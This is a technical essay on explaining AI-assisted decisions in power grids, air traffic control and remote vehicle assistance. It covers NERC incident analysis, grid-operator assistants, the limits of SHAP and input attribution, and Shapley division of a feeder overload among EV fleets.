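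North America has a lower threshold for some events of this kind. Under NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019), an event qualifies for analysis if at least 500 MW of solar, wind or similar plants shut themselves off because of a grid disturbance rather than a fault at the plants. A loss of 2,000 MW or more calls for a detailed report on the sequence, causes and corrective actions. Companies must notify the authorities of certain events immediately, but taking part in the fuller analysis is voluntary. They must still provide data on request, and NERC's regional bodies can order them to preserve it after a serious event.

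NERC also tries to separate analysis from blame. Under its *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020), investigators label a procedure or design "less than adequate" if it failed to prevent the event, and the label does not imply negligence. They look for "latent" conditions, such as poor training or supervision, that contributed to the last person's mistake.

Recording is a separate, mandatory duty. NERC's standard PRC-002 requires recorders at selected important substations and generators, with clocks accurate to within two milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. A newer standard, PRC-028, extends recording to solar plants, wind farms and batteries. The Iberian panel wanted similar arrangements for Europe, including a permanent framework for sharing data and a way to deliver standardised records within 24 hours of a major event.

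### Data centres that left together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the eastern North American grid almost simultaneously, although no grid operator had cut off the data centres. NERC's incident review, published in January 2025, traces the trigger to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment repeatedly reconnected the line, which produced six brief faults in 82 seconds. The line was eventually disconnected as intended.

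They had disconnected themselves in response to dips in voltage. Their backup power systems counted the dips, and a common setting moved the servers to backup power after three within a minute, until staff reconnected them by hand. This was a sensible way for each system to protect its own servers, but the combined disconnections left the grid with far more generation than it needed. As a result, the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, slightly above the normal 60, and the voltage climbed to about 7 per cent above its nominal level. Operators lowered the voltage by removing capacitors from service.

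The failed arrester was the trigger, but similar counting rules explain why so many data centres disconnected at once. Replacing the arrester would leave those rules in place for the next series of faults. An investigator looking only at grid equipment would miss the rules, because they are settings in customers' equipment. NERC's 2019 list of events has a category for solar and wind plants that shut themselves off, but none specifically for customers whose equipment does the same.

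## Explanations that operators can use in time

Investigators had almost a year to explain the Iberian blackout, but operators on duty may have only minutes to respond. A timely explanation changes what operators do while they can still act. Explanations need not change every decision, since operators often choose well without them, but they must change some decisions to help operators run the system.

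Computing the explanation, reading it and acting on it must together fit within the time available. On the invented feeder, suppose the grid operator's software predicts at 9:50 that fleets A, B and C will all start charging at ten. The software takes three seconds to find the reason, an engineer takes a minute to read it, and getting fleet A to postpone its charging by phone takes four minutes. That leaves almost five minutes to spare. An equally accurate explanation at 9:57 would come too late, because arranging the postponement alone takes four minutes.

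### How long operators have

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) puts the time available to grid operators at between a few minutes and several hours. Operators have hours when a forecast shows an overload coming, and minutes after an unexpected fluctuation or equipment failure. Sometimes they have only seconds, as in the last stage of the Iberian blackout. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (Butt and Schäfer, 2024) discusses using learned controllers in emergencies where people are too slow to react. In such emergencies, an explanation can help investigators afterwards, but it cannot help anyone prevent the damage.

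Remote assistants have no such physical deadline, but every waiting car holds up the traffic behind it. California's two-minute threshold for a stoppage event is a rough benchmark, and much of that time can pass before an assistant sees the request.

The time air traffic controllers have to use an explanation depends on where the aircraft are and how fast they are moving. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Two aircraft 65 nautical miles apart, flying towards each other at the same height and at 450 knots each, will reach the 5-mile limit in four minutes. If one aircraft is following another and flying 12 knots faster, it takes five minutes to close the gap by one nautical mile.

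### How an AI assistant for grid operators works

Grid operators traditionally look for solutions by hand and check them in a simulator, as *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes. An AI assistant does the searching and leaves the decision to the operator. The prototype that Fuxjäger and colleagues published in 2023 works in five steps:

1. It monitors the grid for unexpected events and for lines that are about to exceed their limits.
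2. When it finds a problem, a learned controller searches for switching actions that would solve it. These change how lines connect inside a substation, which redirects the power without paying any plant to change its output.
3. It simulates the effect of the actions, including whether the grid could then survive the loss of any single element.
4. It shows the operator a ranked list of the best candidates.
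5. The operator can test the candidates in a simulation before confirming one. The assistant then applies it and goes back to monitoring.

The prototype produced its recommendations in under three seconds, and computing time is even less of an obstacle now. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that its controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds and took 10.2 seconds at most. The simulated grid needed a decision every five minutes, so even the slowest computation would have left an operator more than four and a half minutes. No operator took part, so the results don't show how much of that time a person would need.

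These assistants mostly explain a recommendation by showing its predicted consequences. In a simulated example from *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), the program recommends restoring supply to three loads in a particular order. It reports that the plan is feasible, causes no voltage violations or overloaded lines, restores one critical load and scores highest among the candidate plans. An operator can check all of this without knowing how the program found the plan.

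Predicted consequences are only as reliable as the forecast behind them. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested their switching plans with wind output that differed from the forecast, for example 25 per cent higher in the east and 25 per cent lower in the west. More than 75 per cent of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few made overloads much worse than doing nothing. An operator therefore needs to know which forecast errors would make a good action dangerous. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) also says that operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation as well as the result.

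An explanation based on predicted consequences can also miss the real reason for an action. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built their controller for a competition in which a simulated attacker disconnects lines. Under the competition's rules, an attack is cancelled if one of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region when the grid isn't too heavily loaded, and it opens these lines without first simulating the consequences. An operator shown only predicted line loads would not learn why the lines were open. Such an explanation would have low faithfulness, meaning that it would not match what drove the system. This controller relies on optimisation and simulation rather than a learned decision rule, so avoiding machine learning does not guarantee faithful explanations.

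### Assistants in real control rooms

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has put an assistant called GridOptions into a control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that operators use it the evening before to plan the next day's switching, so they can wait about an hour for results. The first version covers nine substations. It calculates the power flows for every relevant combination of switch positions, then selects 20 to 30 plans by optimisation, without learning from past decisions. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that even simple switching plans could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

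Operators helped design the display. A table compares the plans by how heavily they load the lines and how much switching they need. The detailed results come from the simulator TenneT already uses, and the tool is benchmarked against plans the operators already know. These choices make the reasons easier to check.

GridOptions presents evidence for and against several plans instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this will make operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. It also lists improvements the tool needs, such as uncertainty estimates and a way for operators to enter their own plans for comparison. However, reviewing 25 plans for 30 seconds each takes twelve and a half minutes, which is fine the evening before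 but impossible when a line will overload in five minutes. Koster's master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), therefore studies displays that adapt to the urgency of the decision.

Some tools now act without operator confirmation. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses an AI tool that automatically selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators regularly check the results. An explanation of one activation comes too late to change it, but could still lead operators to intervene before the next.

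Tools that recommend switching actions are at an early stage. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found partly developed, operational versions at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. It says they are confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

The European project AI4REALNET is developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. It began in October 2023 and is due to end in March 2027. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, describes software that combines recommendations, an explainability dashboard and a program that predicts when the AI is likely to fail. The partners planned to integrate these parts at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026. In an emergency, a failure warning may be more useful than a long explanation, because an operator can read "this recommendation is unreliable"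 in a second or two.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust. It gives no results from tests with operators, so it does not show whether the explanations help them.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains relevant information that the person doesn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes this point by reanalysing two experiments in which AI helped people judge texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. The explanations made little difference to decisions about whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what people could tell for themselves.

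Neither experiment involved control-room staff, but the reasoning applies to them too. Grid operators don't need to be told that a line is overloaded if it is already flashing red, but learning that the recommended action will fail if the wind drops might change their minds. The same work suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

Over-trust is harder to detect because explanations can improve decisions on average while making the worst mistakes more common. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

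| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 77 |
| With explanations | 88 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 91 |

In this invented case, explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 77 to 91, but operators also follow more than twice as many wrong recommendations. If ignoring good advice costs a little money and following bad advice blacks out a town, the explanations have made things worse. Researchers therefore need to report what operators do when the AI is wrong, as well as their overall accuracy.

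Users' opinions cannot show whether explanations help them check an AI's answer or only make them more confident in it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief arousals in sleep recordings without AI, with AI that gave no explanations, and with AI that did. One participant wrote that the explanations helped in cases of uncertainty and were often conclusive. Another called the explanation "the confirmation for me", which could mean either.

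Checking an explanation against an expert's account is also not enough. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) tests a language model that helps operators restore monitoring of a damaged grid and answers their follow-up questions. The evaluation compares the model's reasons with reasons a person wrote using the same tool outputs. This comparison can reveal whether the model misreports those outputs, but not whether its answers improve operators' decisions.

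The most relevant recent evidence comes from a study by Procter and colleagues, in which professional air traffic controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both highlight the aircraft that constrain a decision, and Falcon also displays its full plans.

The displays helped the controllers find faults. They could see that Hawk was too cautious. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". Falcon's plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret, and one controller said of Falcon's display that "it is a lot to interpret".

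The controllers' trust also fell when a program repeatedly failed to plan early enough for a pair of aircraft. This is encouraging because it suggests explanations can reduce trust when a system performs badly. But the study is qualitative and has no comparison group without the displays, so it does not measure how much the displays helped. The controllers were also watching the traffic rather than directing it, which probably left them more time to think.

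*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) reserves detailed explanations for training because they would be an unnecessary mental burden in routine operations. After a training exercise, controllers can replay each conflict and see which strategy the program used. Controllers could learn from these replays how a program usually behaves and need less explanation on the job, provided that an update doesn't change that behavior.

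### Explainability rules for aviation

Aviation regulators have begun to turn these ideas into rules. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight (Article 14). It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

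In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA describes the objective of explainability as giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, which is broader than showing why a program produced a particular output. The level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA also wants people to have a workable role, with training, alerts and the ability to override the system and recover, because having a human "in the loop" is not enough.

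According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would also classify AI systems by how much authority they have and adjust the required assurance to their effect on safety. The same approach makes sense for explanations. A controller needs reasons before accepting a suggested change of course, but if a program can issue the instruction itself, the controller first needs an alert and a way to stop it.

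"Suit the operational context" is a better objective than "explain as much as possible", but it is hard to test. Regulators could test it by requiring suppliers to show that most controllers can read an explanation and correctly reject a bad suggestion within a set time. Falcon's full plans might pass that test in a quiet sector but fail in a busy one.

These specifications are a general framework that EASA still has to connect to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would do this in 2026. Even so, aviation has a more concrete plan than road transport, for which the AI Act sets no deadline.

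### Explanations that prevent a collision

An explanation can also go to another road user. In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues propose using explanations to reduce risk when vehicles are in conflict. They consider two vehicles to be in conflict when each could achieve its goals if it controlled the other, but no plan achieves the goals of both.

In their main example, a driverless car suddenly finds an obstacle ahead. It can brake and hit the obstacle, swerve into the roadside, or move into the oncoming lane, where another car is approaching. If it explains the problem to the other car, that car may move over. Schwammberger and colleagues suggest that engineers work through such cases while designing the vehicle:

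1. Identify what each vehicle would have to do to avoid harm.
2. Consider who the other road user might be, such as a human driver or a rival company's car.
3. Find the cases in which that road user's likely reaction would leave too much risk.
4. Check whether an ideal explanation, delivered instantly and understood perfectly, would reduce the risk enough.

If even an ideal explanation would fail, the car needs another safety measure. A real explanation can fail where an ideal one would work, because it takes time to send and understand. To save some of that time, Schwammberger and colleagues propose preparing possible explanations during design, so that the car only has to select the right one. The value of this approach on real roads has yet to be tested.

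They also point out that a cyclist can process "Don't merge!" more easily than "Please do not merge as this car cannot stop in time". The shorter message is an instruction, though, and doesn't explain why. When only seconds are left, an instruction is safer than an explanation, and the reasons can go into a later report.

### The cost of reading

Even when no crash is imminent, the time remote assistants spend reading explanations can create a backlog of requests across a fleet. Suppose 20 assistants each spend 30 seconds on a request, and 35 new requests arrive every minute. The assistants can clear 40 requests a minute, so they keep up. If each request comes with an explanation that takes another 15 seconds to read, they can clear only about 27 a minute, and the backlog grows by about 8 a minute.

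After four minutes, about 33 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits 75 seconds for an assistant and another 45 seconds while the assistant handles the request. The total of two minutes is California's threshold for a stoppage event. After ten minutes, about 83 cars are waiting, and the wait for an assistant exceeds three minutes.

Twenty assistants could keep up with requests only if the explanation added no more than about 4 seconds to each one. Otherwise the company would need 27 assistants to handle the same number of requests. These figures assume a steady flow, but real requests come in bursts, as they did during the San Francisco blackout, so a company would need more spare capacity than this.

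An explanation might also save time, for example by highlighting a traffic light so that the assistant doesn't have to search the video for it. The calculation therefore applies only to explanations that increase total handling time. Companies should measure the effect on handling time with assistants working at a realistic pace, since a test with one request at a time would not show how requests queue.

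### Explaining many requests at once

The best reply to this objection is that a single explanation can cover many cars. Suppose 25 of the 35 requests each minute come from junctions where the same power cut has knocked out the traffic lights. One assistant spends two minutes reading an explanation of the outage and approving an instruction for all the cars in the area. Meanwhile, the other 19 assistants keep answering individual requests, and the backlog grows to about 19 requests. Once the instruction takes effect, only 10 new requests arrive each minute, and the team clears the backlog in a little over a minute.

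A mistaken approval would also reach every car. If police are directing traffic at one of those junctions, an instruction to treat it as an ordinary dark signal could be wrong. The explanation therefore needs to state which junctions it covers and what evidence the system has that the same cause applies to each. Cars that detect something different should still request help.

*Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) examines what explanations people want when they work with multi-robot planners, which find routes for many robots at once, for example in a warehouse. It draws on interviews with four experts and questionnaires from ten. Several participants said that congestion often starts with one "core event", such as a robot blocking a path, which then delays one robot after another. They wanted explanations to identify that event and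 the chain of effects, and to cover the most important robots rather than just one pair.

They also wanted different levels of detail. A manager might need only a summary of performance, while an engineer needs to know which settings to change. An engineer fixing a problem on the warehouse floor could use an explanation immediately, but most participants were researchers or developers, so the study offers only indirect evidence of what engineers on the floor need.

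Finding the core event may not be enough, because many real planners use shortcuts to produce a good route quickly. A robot may take a detour because its planner never considered a better path, even if that path was clear. An explanation that mentions only traffic would then be unfaithful. One interviewee argued that where people work alongside robots, making the robots move as people expect may be more urgent than explaining unexpected movements.

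## Attribution to a controller's inputs

An operator who doubts a controller's advice may want to know which data led to it, since a wrong forecast or a faulty sensor can cause a sound controller to make a bad decision. Input attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. The explanation is usually post hoc, meaning that a separate program computes it after the decision. The program feeds the controller altered data and records how the output changes.

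### Dividing fleet A's 6 MW

On the invented feeder, fleet A's controller sets its charging power in megawatts by the rule 1 + 3L + 2LD. L is 1 if the price is low, D is 1 if departures are near, and each is 0 otherwise. On the evening of the trip both were 1, so A charged at 6 MW. The rule is fixed rather than learned, so it is easy to check an attribution against it.

The calculation has four steps:

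1. Choose the decision to explain, which here is charging at 6 MW.
2. Choose a baseline. Here it is an ordinary price with no departures near, when A draws 1 MW, so there are 5 MW to divide.
3. Replace some of the actual inputs with their baseline values, in every combination, and record what the controller does.
4. Use the changes to divide the 5 MW among the inputs.

| Price | Departures | Fleet A's power |
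|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not near | 1 MW |
| Low | Not near | 4 MW |
| Ordinary | Near | 1 MW |
| Low | Near | 6 MW |

If the price changes first, it adds 3 MW, and departures then add 2 MW. If departures change first, they add nothing, and the price then adds 5 MW. Averaging over the two orders attributes 4 MW to the price and 1 MW to departures. By convention, averaging gives each input half of the 2 MW that occurs only when both change, so the equal split is not a finding about the controller.

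The attribution depends just as much on the baseline. If the baseline is an evening when departures were near but the price was ordinary, the price accounts for all 5 MW. If it is an evening when the price was low but no departures were near, departures account for the whole 2 MW difference.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies this Shapley averaging to a model's inputs. Its baseline is usually a collection of past cases rather than a single one. Suppose the price is low on half of evenings and departures are near on half, independently of each other. A then draws 3 MW on average, and SHAP divides the other 3 MW into 2.25 MW for the price and 0.75 MW for departures. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the rules behind the Shapley value require a separate attribution for each output, so a controller that sets the power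 at ten depots at once needs ten attributions.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. If L and D could take any value between 0 and 1, A's power that evening would rise by 5 MW per unit of L and 2 MW per unit of D. These rates add up to 7 rather than 5 because they describe small changes around the actual evening and do not depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients averages the rates along a straight path from the baseline to the actual inputs, then multiplies each average by the change in that input. For fleet A this gives 4 and 1, the same as the Shapley average, but the two methods can differ for other rules.

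The attribution of 4 and 1 is correct for A's decision, but it doesn't explain why the feeder tripped. If B and C had stayed at 1 MW each, A would have made the same decision with the same attribution, and the feeder would have held at exactly 8 MW. Repeating the calculation for B and C might show that the price dominated their decisions too, which would point to a common cause. It would not show the 8 MW limit, because no controller receives that number.

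### Reserve power in Germany

An early energy study shows how an attribution can describe a model correctly but still be misleading about the grid. *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut, 2021) examined the reserve power that German grid operators activate automatically to correct an imbalance within minutes. A standard control rule with no learned component activates this power. The researchers trained a separate model to reproduce two years of activations at 15-minute intervals from up to 85 inputs, including generation, demand and prices, and then applied SHAP to it.

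With all the inputs available, output from hydroelectric plants ranked at or near the top. But hydro plants supply much of the reserve, so activating the reserve probably caused the hydro output rather than the reverse. When Kruse and colleagues removed the generation that could be supplying the reserve, the most important inputs were scheduled generation, demand and forecasting errors. These are plausible causes, since a wrong forecast leaves supply and demand out of balance.

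SHAP could not have distinguished the two cases, because hydro output did help the model predict activations. The researchers needed to know how the reserve market works to tell them apart. The models also accounted for only about half of the variation in activations, and they did much worse on the last two months of data, which were not used in training. The score of the model with the more plausible causes fell from about 0.5 to below 0.12, where 1 is a perfect fit. Attributions from such a model can suggest hypotheses about the grid, but they are only weak evidence for them.

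### Decisions that follow one another

A reinforcement learning controller learns by trial and reward, and each decision affects the situations it faces later. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) therefore separates three things an attribution might explain: the controller's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome.

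In one example, a driverless vehicle follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, and the vehicle turns right. Without the sign it would choose at random, so the sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. But both routes are equally long, so the sign does not affect the outcome. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, so the sign affects both the turn and the outcome. Attributing the turns to the signs could easily mislead an investigator who wants to know why a trip took so long.

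Attribution can also miss the effect of earlier decisions. Suppose a battery controller buys power at 3 a.m. because it is cheap, and sells at 6 p.m. because the battery is full. An attribution of the evening decision may credit the battery's charge level but not the night price that led the controller to fill it.

Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, since 21 inputs give more than two million combinations of known and hidden inputs for every decision. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to estimate the values instead. The error was low in a small code-breaking game with 53 possible states, where they could calculate the exact values. In much larger versions the estimates stabilized, but there were no exact values to check them against. The estimates also have to keep up with a controller that is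 still learning. When the game-playing program improved quickly, the error rose sharply unless the second model received many more updates than the program did. The researchers have not yet tested whether these explanations help people.

In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid SHAP for such controllers. They consider it unsuitable because a learned policy depends on sequences of situations and actions, which they say makes the attributions unstable. They base this argument on the nature of reinforcement learning, not on a test of their own controllers.

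They trained controllers for the battery of a campus building in Karlsruhe with solar panels, using data from June to September 2024. To measure an input's importance, they removed it, trained the controller again and compared the profits. The results for two learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, include:

| Input removed | Profit gain with A2C | Profit gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | €568 | €223 |
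| Battery charge level | −€294 | −€368 |
| Electricity price | €31 | €310 |
| Humidity | €33 | €342 |
| Current demand | €591 | €436 |

Both controllers clearly need the charge level. The other rows are harder to interpret. Removing humidity hurt A2C about as much as removing the price, while PPO did better without either. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training. Retraining also differs from SHAP in that it measures how well a new controller performs without the removed input, and that controller may have learned to use a substitute.

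Butt and colleagues also fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, to the A2C controller's actions. The tree discharges the battery when its charge is above 90 per cent, a rule that an operator can easily check. But when the tree ran the battery, it earned only €29, compared with €568 for the controller. The rules therefore miss most of what makes the controller profitable and are a poor guide to its less obvious decisions.

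### Methods that disagree

Attribution methods often give different results for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that they frequently disagreed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model of credit risk. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case. Eight inputs were in both methods' top ten, but in a different order, and SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh.

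Even a single attribution method can give different results when the same data are represented differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped one continuous input, a person's age, into bands and left the model unchanged. The model's decision changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases. In 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP attribution changed greatly while the decision stayed the same. A charging company could see a similar effect if it replaced exact prices with price bands.

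Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods compute different quantities. In Fleet A, for example, 5 and 2 are correct rates of change, and 4 and 1 correctly divide the rise from the baseline. This reply defends the mathematics, but an operator who sees "price: 5" on one screen and "price: 4" on another still needs to know what each number measures, and few control-room displays have room for the explanation.

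### Correlated inputs

Inputs that rise and fall together are a problem for SHAP because it has to estimate the controller's output with one of them missing. Engineers can replace the missing input with values from all past cases, or only with values that occurred alongside those of the other inputs.

Suppose the price is low on exactly the evenings when departures are near, and this happens half the time. A's average draw is 3.5 MW, which leaves 2.5 MW to divide between the two inputs. Sampling from all past cases credits the price with 2 MW and departures with 0.5 MW, but it relies on combinations that never occur, such as a low price with no departures near. Sampling only combinations that do occur credits each input with 1.25 MW, because knowing either one reveals the other. Beechey and colleagues point out that this approach can even credit an input that the controller never uses.

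Training the same kind of model again can also reverse the ranking of inputs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that this could happen in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they examined. They prove that when inputs are correlated and equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can simultaneously match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order.

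SHAP computes the right values for each model. The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and report ties where the inputs are interchangeable. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what the data support, but less useful after an incident, when the investigator needs to know what the one controller running the fleet did. The result also means that a software update can make an attribution out of date, even if the new version makes nearly identical decisions.

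### Manipulation

Correlated inputs also let a company manipulate the attribution. Suppose again that the price is low exactly when departures are near. The company could change how A's controller responds to combinations that never occur in practice, so that in those cases it ignores the price and charges at 6 MW if departures are near and 1 MW if they are not. A would charge exactly as before on every real evening, but the attribution against the original baseline would change from 4 for the price and 1 for departures to 0 for the price and 5 for departures. A regulator could run the calculation independently and still conclude that the price had no effect.

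*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that such manipulation works on real explanation methods, and evidence that auditing explanations afterwards is hard. A regulator would do better to inspect the software for a check of this kind, or to look for evenings when the price and departures did not move together.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

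The most serious theoretical objection concerns questions such as "Would this controller charge less if the price rose slightly?" and "Does it respond to this input at all?" Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that popular methods can do no better than random guessing on these questions. The theorem has several conditions:

- The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline, a property called completeness.
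- The method must be linear, meaning that if the inputs have separate effects that simply add up, each input gets what it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The set of possible controllers must be rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the actual input and differently further away. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.
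- The user has only the attribution to go on.

Suppose, for example, that a controller reads only the price, and tonight it charges at 4 MW, which is also its average over the baseline evenings. Completeness then requires the price's attribution to be zero, whether the controller would cut its charging sharply or not at all if the price rose by a penny. The proof shows more generally that, for any two kinds of behaviour near the actual input, there are controllers that behave in those two ways and receive the same attribution.

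Later papers sometimes misdescribe the result. Caraker and colleagues, for example, present it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on trained controllers. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Controllers for chargers and batteries mostly use tabular data, so gradients may be the better choice for questions about small changes to their inputs.

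There are also good arguments in SHAP's defense. If engineers know that a controller is simple, the theorem may not apply. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP provides some information about a decision tree's other decisions if the tree's depth is limited, but none if the tree can be arbitrarily deep. Fleet A's rule is simpler still, and four tests are enough to reveal everything it can do. SHAP may also be better at finding important inputs than at predicting the effect of changing them. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME identified the top inputs correctly in most cases but were partly wrong about the direction of change. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces SHAP's errors to the way it scores combinations of inputs rather than to the Shapley average, and proposes corrected scores.

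### Where input attribution helps

Debugging is the safest use of attribution, because an engineer can treat the result as a hint and test it. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies SHAP to a learned controller for industrial compressed air. Engineers can plot each input's attribution against its value to help judge whether the controller has learned something physically plausible, and break down single decisions to help examine unusual cases.

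Input attribution can also help engineers find out whether a controller relies on inputs that should be irrelevant. If humidity ranks high in a battery controller, they should ask why. A low rank doesn't prove that the controller ignores an input, so they should also vary the input directly and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 trials can test whether a model responds to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a response of a given size, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. At a millisecond per trial, the test would take about 20 seconds.

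The third use is explaining one controller's advice to the person who must act on it. "A plans to charge at 6 MW rather than 1, mainly because the price is low" is short and accurate, and it includes the baseline. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. The checklist belongs in the documentation rather than on the operator's screen. Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose unstable rankings as a foreseeable source of risk. Their argument is strongest where staff act on the ranking, such as by overriding a controller because the wrong input is ranked first.

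## Attribution of a joint outcome to individual agents

Input attribution covers only one controller at a time, so dividing the feeder's overload among the three fleets requires agent attribution. The analyst needs a list of agents, a number that measures the outcome, and a way to calculate what that number would have been if only some of the agents had taken part.

For the feeder, a suitable number is the load above the 8 MW limit. The fleets drew 6, 4 and 3 MW, or 13 MW in total, so there are 5 MW to divide. If an absent fleet draws nothing, the possible combinations are:

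| Fleets charging | Load | Load above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 13 MW | 5 MW |
| A and B | 10 MW | 2 MW |
| A and C | 9 MW | 1 MW |
| B and C | 7 MW | 0 |
| One fleet or none | 6 MW or less | 0 |

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method, leave-one-out, subtracts the outcome without one agent from the outcome with all agents. Without A, the excess would have been 0 rather than 5 MW, so A's contribution is 5 MW. By the same calculation, B's is 4 MW and C's is 3 MW.

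Each figure correctly measures how much smaller the excess would have been without that fleet. But the figures cannot be used as shares of the 5 MW excess, because they add up to 12 MW. Removing A and removing B would eliminate some of the same megawatts. If a regulator ordered each fleet to cut its charging by its own figure, A would keep 1 MW, B and C would get nothing, and the line would carry only 1 MW of its 8 MW capacity.

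### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. The analyst adds the fleets one at a time, records how much each one raises the excess, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
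| C, A, B | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.17 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

The averages add up to 5 MW, apart from rounding. The general formula for agent i's share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n agents, S is any group that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the outcome when only that group takes part. The part in square brackets is what i adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. For A, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together. A's share is therefore 0/3 + 2/6 + 1/6 + 5/3, or about 2.17 MW.

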